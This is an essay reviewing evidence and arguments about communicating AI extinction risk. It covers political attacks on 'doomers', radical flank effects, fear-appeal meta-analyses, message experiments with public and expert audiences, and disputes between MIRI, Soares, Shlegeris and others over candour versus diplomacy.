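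Alexander's October essay, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, has a good answer to the claim that the companies invented the danger, which he thinks would be an incredibly stupid plot. Independent researchers are about as worried as company employees. Some former employees gave up large sums to speak freely, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked about $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise the company. And Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was already debating the destruction of humanity with Yudkowsky in October 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed and before he worked in technology.

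President Trump, who dislikes the warnings for other reasons, unintentionally made a similar point when he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Share prices slipped that morning at the prospect of a slower build-out. This suggests the warnings are not a sales pitch, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

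None of this refutes Serazio, because sincere people can produce good advertising by accident, as Karpf thinks they have. If he and Serazio are right, companies have hurt pessimists' credibility by making warnings about AI look like advertising. Someone who has heard a firm call its product a threat to humanity while preparing to sell shares may assume that Yudkowsky is selling something too.

### "Doomer" as a political label

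People who work on AI policy worry that extreme claims make modest bills harder to pass. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI in 2024 that it is better to promote a few ideas that would be good in any future than to bet on proposals that depend on one very confident account of the risk. He also said he increasingly disagreed with calls for licences and a worldwide halt.

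Clark's caution did not protect him from criticism. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, replied to one of Clark's posts by accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). In other words, he was accusing the company of using fear to get rules written in its own favor. He also blamed it for a "frenzy" of state regulation.

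The next month he called the whole field the "Doomer Industrial Complex". According to Roytburg, he presented public distrust of AI as the product of $1 billion from a few rich effective altruists. He drew on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with extinction and traced much of their money to a small circle of donors. To show that the money had worked, he cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in many other ways. Adelstein replied that most Americans worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which those donors don't talk about. Open Philanthropy, the largest donor, said it supported nonpartisan work and saw enormous potential in AI.

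In September 2026, President Trump wrote that AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX" and named himself the "Hoax Buster". Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, notes that he has also called climate change, the Russia investigation and his impeachments hoaxes. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reports that the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" and that Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology.

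*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) sorts more than 10,000 posts from dozens of accounts on X into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", and criticizing METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. All nine had been around for some time, and each rose sharply immediately after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts had links to the White House, the AI industry or its political groups, though some had no known ties to any of them. Johnston picked the accounts because they were spreading these attacks, so his count can't show how common the attacks were on X or whether they changed anyone's mind.

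Sacks and his allies mostly went after Anthropic, Open Philanthropy, METR and people who want regulation, few of whom think doom is near-certain. Yudkowsky and Soares are probably partly responsible for the label, since nobody could call a supporter of safety tests a doomer if no one were predicting doom. But the attacks grew when regulation looked more likely, and Trump has called many other inconvenient things hoaxes, so his side would very likely have found another label without those predictions.

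It is also unclear whether the label worked. The day after Trump's posts, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that by mid-October a new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, had assigned Michael to set up a system for reporting AI incidents, and that the main campaign fund opposed to AI regulation had received no new donations that quarter.

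The November elections went badly for the industry's allies as well. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) counts $44.4 million of spending by groups that favour safety rules or oppose the AI industry on populist grounds, against $27.9 million by the pro-industry side. Two of the populist groups tried to defeat 11 candidates, all of whom lost. *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* (Spicer, 2026) concluded that the author's party had lost ground on AI safety and should write Trump's AI accord into law.

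These results make it hard to believe that talk of extinction has destroyed support for AI regulation in the United States. They don't show that voters find near-certain doom credible. Many voters were motivated by electricity bills, water and jobs, and regulation might have been even more popular if no one had mentioned extinction.

### Whether extreme claims help moderates

Defenders of the pessimists sometimes argue that an extreme position makes a moderate one look reasonable. A law on safety testing, for example, seems like a small request compared with a worldwide halt. Sociologists call this a positive radical flank effect. Critics of the pessimists fear the negative version, in which the radicals discredit everyone associated with them.

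Other movements provide evidence for the positive version. In *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights*, Herbert Haines (1984) tracked the income of American civil rights organisations from 1957 to 1970 and found that white donors gave more to moderate groups as black militancy and urban riots increased. Ostarek, Simpson, Rogers and colleagues (2024) surveyed people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's M25 motorway for a week. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a much milder group. Both findings are correlational, so something else may explain part of the pattern.

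Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested the effect in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, using two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement and a second group that was either moderate or radical. When the second group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, the moderate group seemed less radical by comparison and so won more support, but a radical agenda alone had no such effect.

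This weakens the argument as it applies to MIRI, whose agenda is radical but whose tactics are books, interviews and meetings with officials. The experiments would better support the argument as it applies to Stop AI's blockades. They don't justify violence, because participants judged descriptions of groups on a screen, whereas real attacks also bring arrests, fear and new laws. Chenoweth and Schock (2015) compared mass nonviolent campaigns across the twentieth century and found that having an armed group on the same side did not reliably help and tended to reduce participation.

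The comparison also depends on the audience knowing there are two groups. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg described them separately, so participants were unlikely to confuse them. A member of Congress would need to know that MIRI wants a worldwide halt while Open Philanthropy has paid for alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and Sacks puts both in the same "complex".

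## What experiments show about frightening messages

Some critics of doom talk predict that people will give up if they hear a terrifying message and see no way to prevent the danger. Psychologists call such messages fear appeals and have tested similar predictions since the 1950s, mostly with messages about smoking, HIV, road safety and cancer. More recent experiments have used messages about climate change and AI.

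### Threat and efficacy

The main theory in this research is Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, published in 1992. *Une méta-analyse des appels à la peur* (Allen and Witte, 2004) explains that people first weigh how bad a threat is and how likely it is to happen to them. If it seems trivial or improbable, they ignore the message. If it seems serious, they become frightened and consider whether the recommended remedy works (response efficacy) and whether they can carry it out (self-efficacy).

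People who are satisfied on both points try to control the danger, usually by doing what the message recommends. People who doubt either one try to control their fear instead. They may deny that the threat applies to them, stop thinking about it, or decide that someone is manipulating them and refuse to listen.

Witte's model implies that many listeners will protect themselves by disbelieving the message or avoiding the subject, whereas LeCun expected them to believe the pessimists and become depressed. If the model is right, pessimists who offer no remedy could lose credibility even with people who would otherwise have found their argument sound.

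AI doesn't fit the model neatly, because nobody can halt its development alone, whereas a smoker can remove much of their own danger by quitting. Someone might believe that a worldwide halt would work and feel able to write to their representative, yet still expect governments to do nothing. The model doesn't separately account for doubt about whether others will act, which is probably the main doubt that readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* have about the remedy.

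### What the large reviews found

*A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) combined the results of more than 100 articles and found that stronger fear appeals persuaded people more. The average correlations were small, at 0.14 with attitudes, 0.11 with intentions and 0.15 with behaviour. A correlation of 0.15 means that the strength of the message accounts for about 2% of the variation in people's behaviour.

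Stronger messages also produced more denial and avoidance, with a correlation of 0.20. These defensive reactions were most common when a strong threat came with weak efficacy, as Witte's model predicts. The model also implies that threat and efficacy multiply each other's effects, but Witte and Allen found no significant sign of this, and each seemed to help separately.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples from 127 articles, with 27,372 participants. It compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none. It measured the difference as *d*, the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. The average *d* across attitudes, intentions and behaviour was 0.29. It was 0.43 when the message included a statement about efficacy and 0.21 when it did not.

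Tannenbaum and colleagues counted any efficacy statement, whether it said that the remedy worked or that the reader could carry it out. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) separated the two kinds in 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants, and covered only intentions and behaviour. Fear appeals were more effective when they told people that the remedy works. Telling people they could carry it out made no clear difference, although very few experiments had varied that statement by itself.

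The table converts some of these results into the chance that a randomly chosen person who saw the frightening message would be more persuaded than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group. If the message had no effect, the chance would be 50%. The conversion assumes that scores follow a bell curve.

| Type of fear appeal | Source | *d* | Chance of being more persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
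| All | Tannenbaum and colleagues | 0.29 | 58% |
| With an efficacy statement | Tannenbaum and colleagues | 0.43 | 62% |
| Without an efficacy statement | Tannenbaum and colleagues | 0.21 | 56% |
| Says the remedy works | Bigsby and Albarracín | 0.35 | 60% |
| Casts doubt on the remedy | Bigsby and Albarracín | 0.23 | 56% |
| About the environment | Bigsby and Albarracín | 0.06 | 52% |

The environmental result is worrying for AI warnings because climate change, like AI, is a problem that individuals cannot solve alone. But the result comes from only 11 comparisons. Tannenbaum and colleagues, who also counted attitudes, found an effect size of 0.24 for messages about the environment and society. Frightening messages on such subjects may change attitudes more than intentions.

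Tannenbaum and colleagues also compared highly and moderately frightening messages, using 21 samples from experiments with at least three levels of fear. The two kinds worked about equally well (*d* = −0.05), so making a fairly frightening message more frightening seems to gain nothing, though the margin of error is wide. Messages that stressed both how bad the danger was and how exposed the reader was to it did work better (*d* = 0.39) than messages that stressed neither (*d* = 0.12). One breast cancer leaflet, for example, told women that one in fourteen would develop the disease and added, "You also run that risk!", which is very different from telling people that they will almost certainly die.

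### Whether fear appeals backfire

Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired by leaving people further from the recommended attitude or behaviour than a milder message or none would have. Taken at face value, this is strong evidence against the idea that frightening people without offering a remedy makes them less likely to act.

Other psychologists think this reads too much into weak studies. *Threatening communication*, a 2013 review by Peters, Ruiter and Kok, included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did. In the six studies that qualified, a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. Six studies are not many, but they measured whether people acted, while most of the larger collection measured only what people thought or intended.

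In one of the experiments Tannenbaum and colleagues collected, Smerecnik and Ruiter told some participants that condoms could prevent HIV infection, and others that "Even while using a condom, it is possible to become infected". A more frightening message had a large positive effect (*d* = 0.76) with the encouraging statement and a slightly negative effect (−0.19) with the discouraging one. Only 30 people took part in each comparison, so the negative result could easily be chance. In a larger experiment, Wong and Cappella tested anti-smoking messages on about 280 people in each comparison. The effect of their frightening message was 0.81 when it came with a convincing remedy and −0.01 when it did not, so without one the message failed but did not backfire.

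The average effect of 0.29 may also hide a minority of messages that make things worse, even if nobody has identified what those messages have in common. In the studies Tannenbaum and colleagues collected, about 85% of the variation between results reflected real differences rather than chance, so some fear appeals work much better than others. The two sides still disagree about whether frightening messages backfire, but they agree that such messages do little for people who feel unable to act, and that speakers should offer a remedy whenever they can.

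Even the optimistic reading gives little support to unconditional doom claims. A fear appeal, by definition, warns of what will happen unless people follow its advice. In the experiments "without an efficacy statement", the message still recommended an action, such as vaccination, but did not assure readers that it would work or that they could do it. Readers could rely on what they already knew about vaccines. Someone told that humanity will almost surely die and that there is not much anyone can do has no such advice to follow.

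The closest experiments tested messages that cast doubt on the remedy. Bigsby and Albarracín found only 17 such comparisons, with 1,311 participants. The messages still had a positive average effect, but the estimates were too imprecise to tell whether casting doubt on a remedy is worse than not discussing whether it works. When messages said the remedy was both ineffective and hard to carry out, the results leaned negative but were not statistically significant. Researchers seldom run such experiments, probably because they consider it unethical to persuade people that they cannot protect themselves.

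The conditional claim in the 2025 book is much closer to an ordinary fear appeal, because it names a danger and a way to avoid it. Bigsby and Albarracín advise anyone writing a fear appeal to always say that the remedy works. A pessimist who doubts that governments will agree to a halt can still do this honestly, by saying that superintelligence cannot kill anyone if nobody builds it. But the experiments do not show whether that statement still helps when the speaker also admits the doubt.

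Changing behaviour is also harder than changing opinions. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a 2024 review of 54 articles, found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the articles measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found that adding a frightening message to a flipchart about tetanus did not change the vaccination rate.

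### Climate messages

Climate change is probably the closest parallel to AI, since both involve a global danger that individuals can reduce only by getting governments and companies to act. In a trial published in 2024, with 59,440 people in 63 countries, Vlasceanu and colleagues tested 11 ways of encouraging people to care about climate change or act on it. One was a message that presented its consequences in a "doom and gloom" style.

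The doom message increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by about 12%, more than any other approach. But it reduced the effort they put into a tedious number-sorting task that paid for planting real trees. None of the 11 approaches increased effort on that task, and several others reduced it, so some participants may have been tired from the earlier parts of the study. Even so, the result is a reason not to judge a message by how far it spreads. A podcast episode about extinction might reach millions of people because it is frightening, yet leave them less willing to do anything laborious about it.

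Whether a gloomy message discourages people may depend on what they are gloomy about. Marlon and colleagues (2019) asked Americans about two kinds of hope and two kinds of doubt about climate change. Some people were hopeful because they thought humans could solve the problem, and others because they expected God or nature to take care of it. Some doubted that enough people would act, and others thought that nothing could be done. Hope in human action and doubt that enough people would act were both associated with more support for climate policy and more willingness to take political action. Expecting God or nature to solve the problem and believing that nothing could be done were associated with less of both.

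This was a survey, so it can't show that the beliefs made people willing to act. People who are already active may notice more reasons for both hope and frustration. But the survey suggests that pessimists can avoid discouraging people without sounding optimistic. MIRI now holds that a halt would prevent the catastrophe but that governments probably won't agree to one, which resembles the doubt that accompanied activism in the survey. The Bankless hosts' impression was that nobody could do much, which is more like the fatalism that did not accompany activism.

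### Tests on the general public

The first tests of messages about AI extinction were fairly simple. Barten's *Paper Summary* (2023) describes one from early 2023, in which Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of such risks, tested messages on American and Dutch readers. A follow-up, *AI X-risk in the News*, had people rate the risk from 0 to 10 before and after seeing an article or video, and asked whether they would vote for a moratorium on AI development. Otto Barten later said that the organisation's first two measurements put public awareness of the risk at 7% in early 2023 and 12% in mid-2023.

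Those tests took place just as the subject was becoming widely known, so their results may not apply to people who have since heard about it many times. One reader also objected that the participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and that its American users are unusually liberal and educated. About 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. People who are asked twice may also guess that the researchers want the second answer to be higher.

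In a pilot study by Wilson, people spent about three minutes reading an article on superintelligence. Afterwards, 52% were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56% were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. The article gave a calm explanation, using an example from Ajeya Cotra about a young businessperson, and did not tell readers that they were almost certain to die.

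Johanna's Oxford master's dissertation, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, is the most useful test for comparing tones. It randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three articles said advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, through misuse or by escaping control. One described only the dangers, one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

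The frightening article did most to raise both people's estimates of the existential risk and their support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Among its readers, 9% rated the risk as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who rated it as extremely low was two thirds lower than in the control group. But readers found the article less credible than the hopeful one, which partly offset its effect on their estimates of the risk. This is modest experimental support for the critics' claim that alarming messages reduce credibility, although the article was persuasive overall.

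All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among people who read the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were small enough to be due to chance. People who felt more fear supported regulation more, but so did people who thought regulation would work, and the hopeful article was better at convincing readers that it would. The frightening and hopeful articles both slightly increased people's intention to read or talk about the subject.

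If these results hold up, frightening messages work better for campaigners who want a halt than for those who want ordinary regulation. Pessimists and moderates might then both be right about which message works best for their own cause. But the study used only one article for each tone, so something else about the writing may explain the differences, as Barten pointed out. Johanna also warned that the study tested too many things without firm predictions, which makes some chance findings likely. And people who say they would support a pause may not do anything to bring one about.

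Three online experiments did not support another charge against extinction warnings, that they distract people from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed 10,800 participants news headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or the benefits of AI. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern throughout.

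This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the distraction charge, because the samples were large and the researchers registered their plans in advance. It is weaker evidence about politicians or journalists, who have limited time and may have to choose between a hearing on extinction and a hearing on hiring software.

Worried people also do not necessarily act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public action. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot relate the extinction story to their own lives. Tannenbaum and colleagues' results cast some doubt on the first explanation. In 89 of their 248 samples, people saw messages that explicitly mentioned death, and the tests did not support predictions that mentioning death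 would weaken messages which challenged something people took pride in. But those messages concerned deaths that readers could help prevent, for instance by giving up smoking, and the extinction of everyone may be harder to think about.

### Tests on interested audiences and experts

The closest thing to a test of the pessimists' own message was an event at Harvard in March 2026. Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then spent about 35 minutes answering objections from Greg Kestin of the physics department before taking audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the results of surveys that Kestin and Soares gave attendees before and after the event. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both.

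Estimates of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose modestly. The mean rose by about six points, to 56.9%. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, because people chose from seven ranges and it moved up by one, from 40–60% to 60–80%. Most people gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it.

Prior knowledge made a large difference. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. The experts may have known more of the objections or already made up their minds. Two people are too few to show that experts react against the message.

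The result is weak evidence against the idea that a speaker who is nearly certain of doom automatically repels newcomers. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, there was no comparison group, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker even though the survey was anonymous. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left unconvinced. Soares also co-authored the study, so he was helping to evaluate his own talk.

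Respondents had to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", so their answers were closer to the conditional claim than to an overall p(doom). The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. The survey did not measure whether people felt hopeless or planned to do anything.

Field's survey included an experiment on people who knew more about AI. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after reading a short passage. Field randomly assigned each participant one of four passages: the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the alignment problem, Bill Joy's older warning about dangerous technologies, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article that did not mention extinction.

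Participants' opinions shifted slightly towards greater concern, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the dramatic scenario did no better than the WIRED article. Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing. One participant complained that their reading had "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

Field suggests that experts have settled views of AI that a short reading cannot shift. That may be right, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text, and with groups that small it would be easy to miss an effect the size of the average fear appeal's. After Gates's interviews, about half of the researchers reported a lasting change in their beliefs, which suggests that experts may respond better to a conversation than to a few pages of text. However, the two studies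 used different methods, and the interviews had no comparison group.

### Certainty, time and audience

Johanna varied the tone of the message, Hoes and Gilardi varied the kind of risk, and Field varied the author and style. None of them varied the stated probability of extinction, so their results can't separate the effect of calling extinction near-certain from the effect of mentioning it at all.

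An experiment could separate the effect of near-certainty from the effect of offering no remedy by using four versions of an article. Two would put the risk at 20% and two at 95%, and one of each pair would add that an international halt could prevent the catastrophe. If near-certainty does harm mainly when there is no remedy, mentioning the halt should help more at 95% than at 20%. If the extra benefit were *d* = 0.22, the gap between fear appeals with and without efficacy statements in Tannenbaum and colleagues' meta-analysis, detecting it reliably would take about 650 people per version, or 2,600 in all. That is a little over twice the size of Johanna's study and a quarter of the size of Hoes and Gilardi's.

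Such an experiment would still miss slow effects if it measured people's reactions only once. About four fifths of the samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues classified by timing were measured on the same day as the message. Some LessWrong readers described distress that lasted for months, and a student may take a year to decide against a career in AI safety. Repetition may matter as well. People who follow Yudkowsky have heard the same forecast many times from someone they trust, which is very different from reading one article by a stranger for a small payment.

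The experiments also rarely test the people whose reactions most worry critics. About half of the samples in Bigsby and Albarracín's collection were people aged 18 to 22, and most of the messages concerned the recipients' own health. The main experimental evidence on AI researchers comes from Field's 87 participants, and none of the AI studies tested legislators or their staff. Officials may act on a 95% forecast they privately find absurd if voters are frightened, or do nothing about one they find convincing if colleagues would laugh.

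## The reply that honesty comes first

Many pessimists would not stop claiming that doom is near-certain just because the claim was shown to frighten people or annoy officials. They think that someone who expects a catastrophe should say so, and many also think that candour works better than tact. The second belief is a prediction that evidence could refute, but a duty to be candid could hold even if candour did harm.

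### The case for candour

The argument starts from the ordinary rule against misstating one's beliefs. Most people allow some exceptions, but few would allow one when the listener's life may be at stake.

People also can't respond well to a danger that others hide from them. A doctor who conceals a fatal illness deprives the patient of time to prepare. In the pessimists' view, concealing the danger of AI is worse, because the public could still press governments to prevent it. This part of the argument works best for the conditional claim, because if nothing could be done, the only reason to warn people would be respect for them.

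Publicly understating its estimates of the risk may also damage a group from within. Newcomers learn the field partly from public statements, so the group will end up teaching these softened estimates to its own recruits. Members can no longer tell which colleagues mean what they say, which makes it hard to agree on a plan. And if a journalist finds a private message giving a much higher estimate, outsiders have good reason to doubt everything else the group has told them.

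While defending the 2022 "death with dignity" post, Bensinger also objected to any norm that sets a higher bar for sharing a high p(doom) than for sharing a low one, since both are factual claims about the world. The reader he was answering denied wanting such a norm. The reader's complaint was that Yudkowsky had announced an extreme figure without explaining his reasons or what had changed his mind. It would be fair to ask an optimist for the same explanation.

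Log odds give a rough way to apply an equal standard. Suppose a listener starts from 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, which was the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

| Estimate | Odds of doom | Change in odds the evidence must justify |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (LeCun's upper limit) | 1 to 9,999 | divide by about 526 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | multiply by about 2 |
| 95% (Yudkowsky's lower limit) | 19 to 1 | multiply by 361 |

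By this measure LeCun has at least as much to prove as someone who says 95%, so it is a double standard to demand a detailed argument only from the pessimist. But a moderate has far less to prove than either.

A critic might answer that claims deserve more care when being wrong would do more damage. That is reasonable, but it doesn't clearly favour the critics, because although a false alarm could cause despair and waste careers, false reassurance could leave everyone unprepared for a disaster they might have prevented.

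### Reputation and the charge of cowardice

In *“PR” is corrosive; “reputation” is not* (2021), Anna Salamon, another co-founder of CFAR, distinguished two ways of caring what others think. People who protect their reputation, or their honour, keep to a fixed standard and try to be known for it. Her example is the Lannister family in Game of Thrones, who always pay their debts. People who manage public relations, without any such standard, try to predict which words will upset somebody and avoid them. Salamon thought this makes people afraid of imagined dangers and tends to stop them from communicating anything.

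One later reviewer agreed that protecting one's honour and managing PR are different procedures, and that only the first has a natural limit, because someone managing PR can always find more people they might upset. The reviewer doubted that the words "honour" and "PR" reliably lead people to the right procedure, and thought readers should check for themselves whether managing PR makes them fearful.

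Salamon's distinction supports giving every audience the same p(doom). It doesn't favour pessimists over moderates, because someone who tells everyone 10% can earn the same reputation for honesty. It also allows tact, since a speaker can choose words the listener will understand without changing the meaning.

Connor Leahy, head of the AI company Conjecture, and a co-writer who signs as Gabe made a harsher version of this argument in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023). They described people in AI safety who privately thought that all progress towards human-level AI should stop, but who considered a halt infeasible and so publicly backed something milder without saying what they really wanted. Leahy and Gabe called this lying, even if every sentence was true, because it predictably leaves others with false beliefs.

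Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, a company's promise to add safeguards as its models become more capable. Safety researchers praised these policies much more loudly than they called for a halt. As a result, Leahy and Gabe said, people kept telling them that they were a small minority and that most of the field thought companies could continue safely.

Suppose an official consults 20 experts, of whom 12 privately want a halt but only two say so. The official will conclude that 10% of the field wants a halt, when the true share is 60%. The ten who keep quiet also make the two who speak look like cranks. All of this can happen without anyone saying anything false.

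Several readers accepted the worry but objected to the word "lying". One thought "misleading" was fairer, and pointed out that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 if that is all the legislature will pass, as long as they don't hide their preference for $20. This seems right, and it is compatible with most of Leahy and Gabe's advice, because a researcher can support a scaling policy while also saying that a halt would be better.

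Leahy and Gabe went further than most defenders of honesty. They thought people should be honest even if it seemed to increase the chance of doom, partly because deception has more unintended consequences than people expect. Yet they hoped leading organisations would say that a sane world would stop, and that otherwise there is "more than a 10% chance" that everyone dies. Many moderates could sign that statement, so an argument for honesty is not in itself an argument for saying the chance is 95%.

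### MIRI's reasons for bluntness

*MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (MIRI, 2024), by the organization's communications manager, Gretta Duleba, explains how MIRI meant to win support for a worldwide halt. Legislators usually trade concessions until a bill can pass, and MIRI expected that process to weaken any AI law until it no longer prevented extinction. It thought legislators would pass a strong enough law only if they came to believe that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children.

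Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic. They told her to save up credibility and stay inside the Overton window, the range of positions that people can voice in politics without being dismissed. She gave three reasons for declining:

- Plenty of organisations already took the pragmatic approach, and many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private, so somebody needed to say the same thing in public.
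- Audiences were numb to ordinary politics and could tell when someone was manipulating them.
- Only the full message would motivate a step as drastic as a worldwide halt.

Duleba acknowledged that officials might discount MIRI or stop inviting it in the short term. She expected MIRI to keep a reputation as "straight shooters", which is the kind of reputation Salamon had in mind. But she defended bluntness mainly because she thought it had the best chance of success, so evidence about how audiences react is relevant to her argument.

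The argument that others were already being pragmatic supports a division of labour in which MIRI gives the alarming message and other groups negotiate. It gives those groups no reason to change, and it would no longer apply if they all became as blunt as MIRI. The argument that only the full message is enough assumes that a halt is necessary. Someone who thinks safety tests and better security would remove much of the danger can gain a lot from an ordinary compromise.

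Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy took roughly that view in *lukeprog's quick takes*. He thought most concrete progress on the worst risks, such as chip export controls and the draft code of practice for the EU's AI Act, had come from dozens of people working mostly behind the scenes for years. He added that writings on AI risk had influenced many of them long before, so quiet work may depend on someone speaking up first.

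### Soares on courage

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares argued that more people should say what they actually believe about AI, loudly and often, especially if they work in policy. He thought listeners would treat a belief in extinction risk as shameful if the speaker seemed ashamed of it, and would be more likely to see an obvious and serious threat if the speaker did. He also advised people to remember that Nobel laureates, heads of AI companies and the most cited researchers all say there is a real problem.

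His strongest example is a dinner with an elected official in late 2024. Soares had urged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest concern they raised was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that AI would improve itself, become superintelligent and wipe humanity "completely off the map", perhaps starting within three years.

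Soares also described how people responded when asked to endorse *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of the seven national security professionals he and Yudkowsky approached, five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. People they reached through distant connections, including the economist Ben Bernanke and the geneticist George Church, were also unusually receptive. But few of the celebrities they emailed without an introduction replied. Most people working in AI and most elected officials declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book privately would not do so publicly.

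This is better evidence than a page of blurbs, because Soares reported many of the refusals. The sample is still small and uneven, and he admitted that his team's table of whom they had asked "quickly devolved into chaos". Endorsers may also think a book is important without accepting its forecast. The LessWrong moderator who chose the post for wider attention called its argument "only moderately convincing" for such reasons, and wanted proper research on which kinds of rhetoric work with which audiences.

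Other people's experiences support parts of his case. A PauseAI organiser once hoped to recruit people through other complaints about AI and persuade them about extinction risk later. When the people running a Facebook group of about 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI shared PauseAI's material, nobody took it up. A campaign about copyright also attracted little attention, and the organiser now leads with extinction in everything. The group may have been a poor choice, but the result suggests that a more palatable message isn't always more effective.

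Someone who had worked on a report written mostly in 2023 agreed with Soares about 2025 but not about earlier years. They said that people behind the scenes had strongly resisted printing even the words "extinction" and "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI as capable as a human), and that pushing harder would have been counterproductive. If so, candour did have drawbacks in 2023, and its advocates in 2025 were partly benefiting from changed circumstances.

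### Shlegeris and the dispute over SB 1047

Buck Shlegeris agreed that people shouldn't seem ashamed of their views, but thought it was a mistake to treat a claim as obvious when the listener doesn't find it obvious. Listeners may wonder whether the speaker is an ideologue or thinks they are stupid, and may no longer feel free to ask why anyone would believe the claim. Shlegeris tries to signal that "AI is a huge deal" is much easier to accept than the idea that an AI might want to take our things. He admitted getting this wrong in a talk.

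Soares replied that by courage he meant stating the real worry plainly, not being condescending or rude. He said a person can do this while telling a senator that the two of them needn't agree and can work together on other things. In his example, someone who fears superintelligence shows courage by saying "this is your most likely cause of death" rather than talking only about terrorists making biological weapons.

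Shlegeris also argued that the dinner was evidence that a particular belief went over well with one official, not that the manner of expressing it mattered. This is a good objection, since the official already held that belief before anyone at the table showed any courage. But the story does show that the other guests had misjudged the official, and they may have wasted a chance to discuss what worried them all.

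They disagreed most sharply about SB 1047, a California bill that would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. While supporters were drafting it, Soares advised them to be much more explicit about extinction and to ask for strong, enforceable rules. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. One of the drafters, a friend of Soares, thought the outcome proved his advice "dead wrong", because the bill had been slightly too controversial and a milder one might have become law.

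Soares drew the opposite lesson. Senator Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance had described such regulation as a burden in the race with China or a gift to established companies. They were treating AI as a normal young industry, which suggested to Soares that they had never heard the real argument. He also thought it looked "fishy" for supporters of the regulation to ask for annual reports if they truly expected everyone to die.

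He conceded that each of them had interpreted the same events to fit their existing view, so the veto could not settle the matter. The drafter later said that the endorsements for the book were "slightly breaking" their model of what people in Washington would accept, but was still unsure whether a bolder bill would have done better in 2023.

Shlegeris asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it because it was stronger. The AI companies and investors who lobbied against it certainly would not have. Soares recalled predicting at the time that his version would be less likely to pass but better for public debate, though he allowed that hindsight might be affecting his memory. Both men seem to accept that a blunter bill would have been less likely to pass, but they differ over how much a failed bill can achieve by changing what people talk about.

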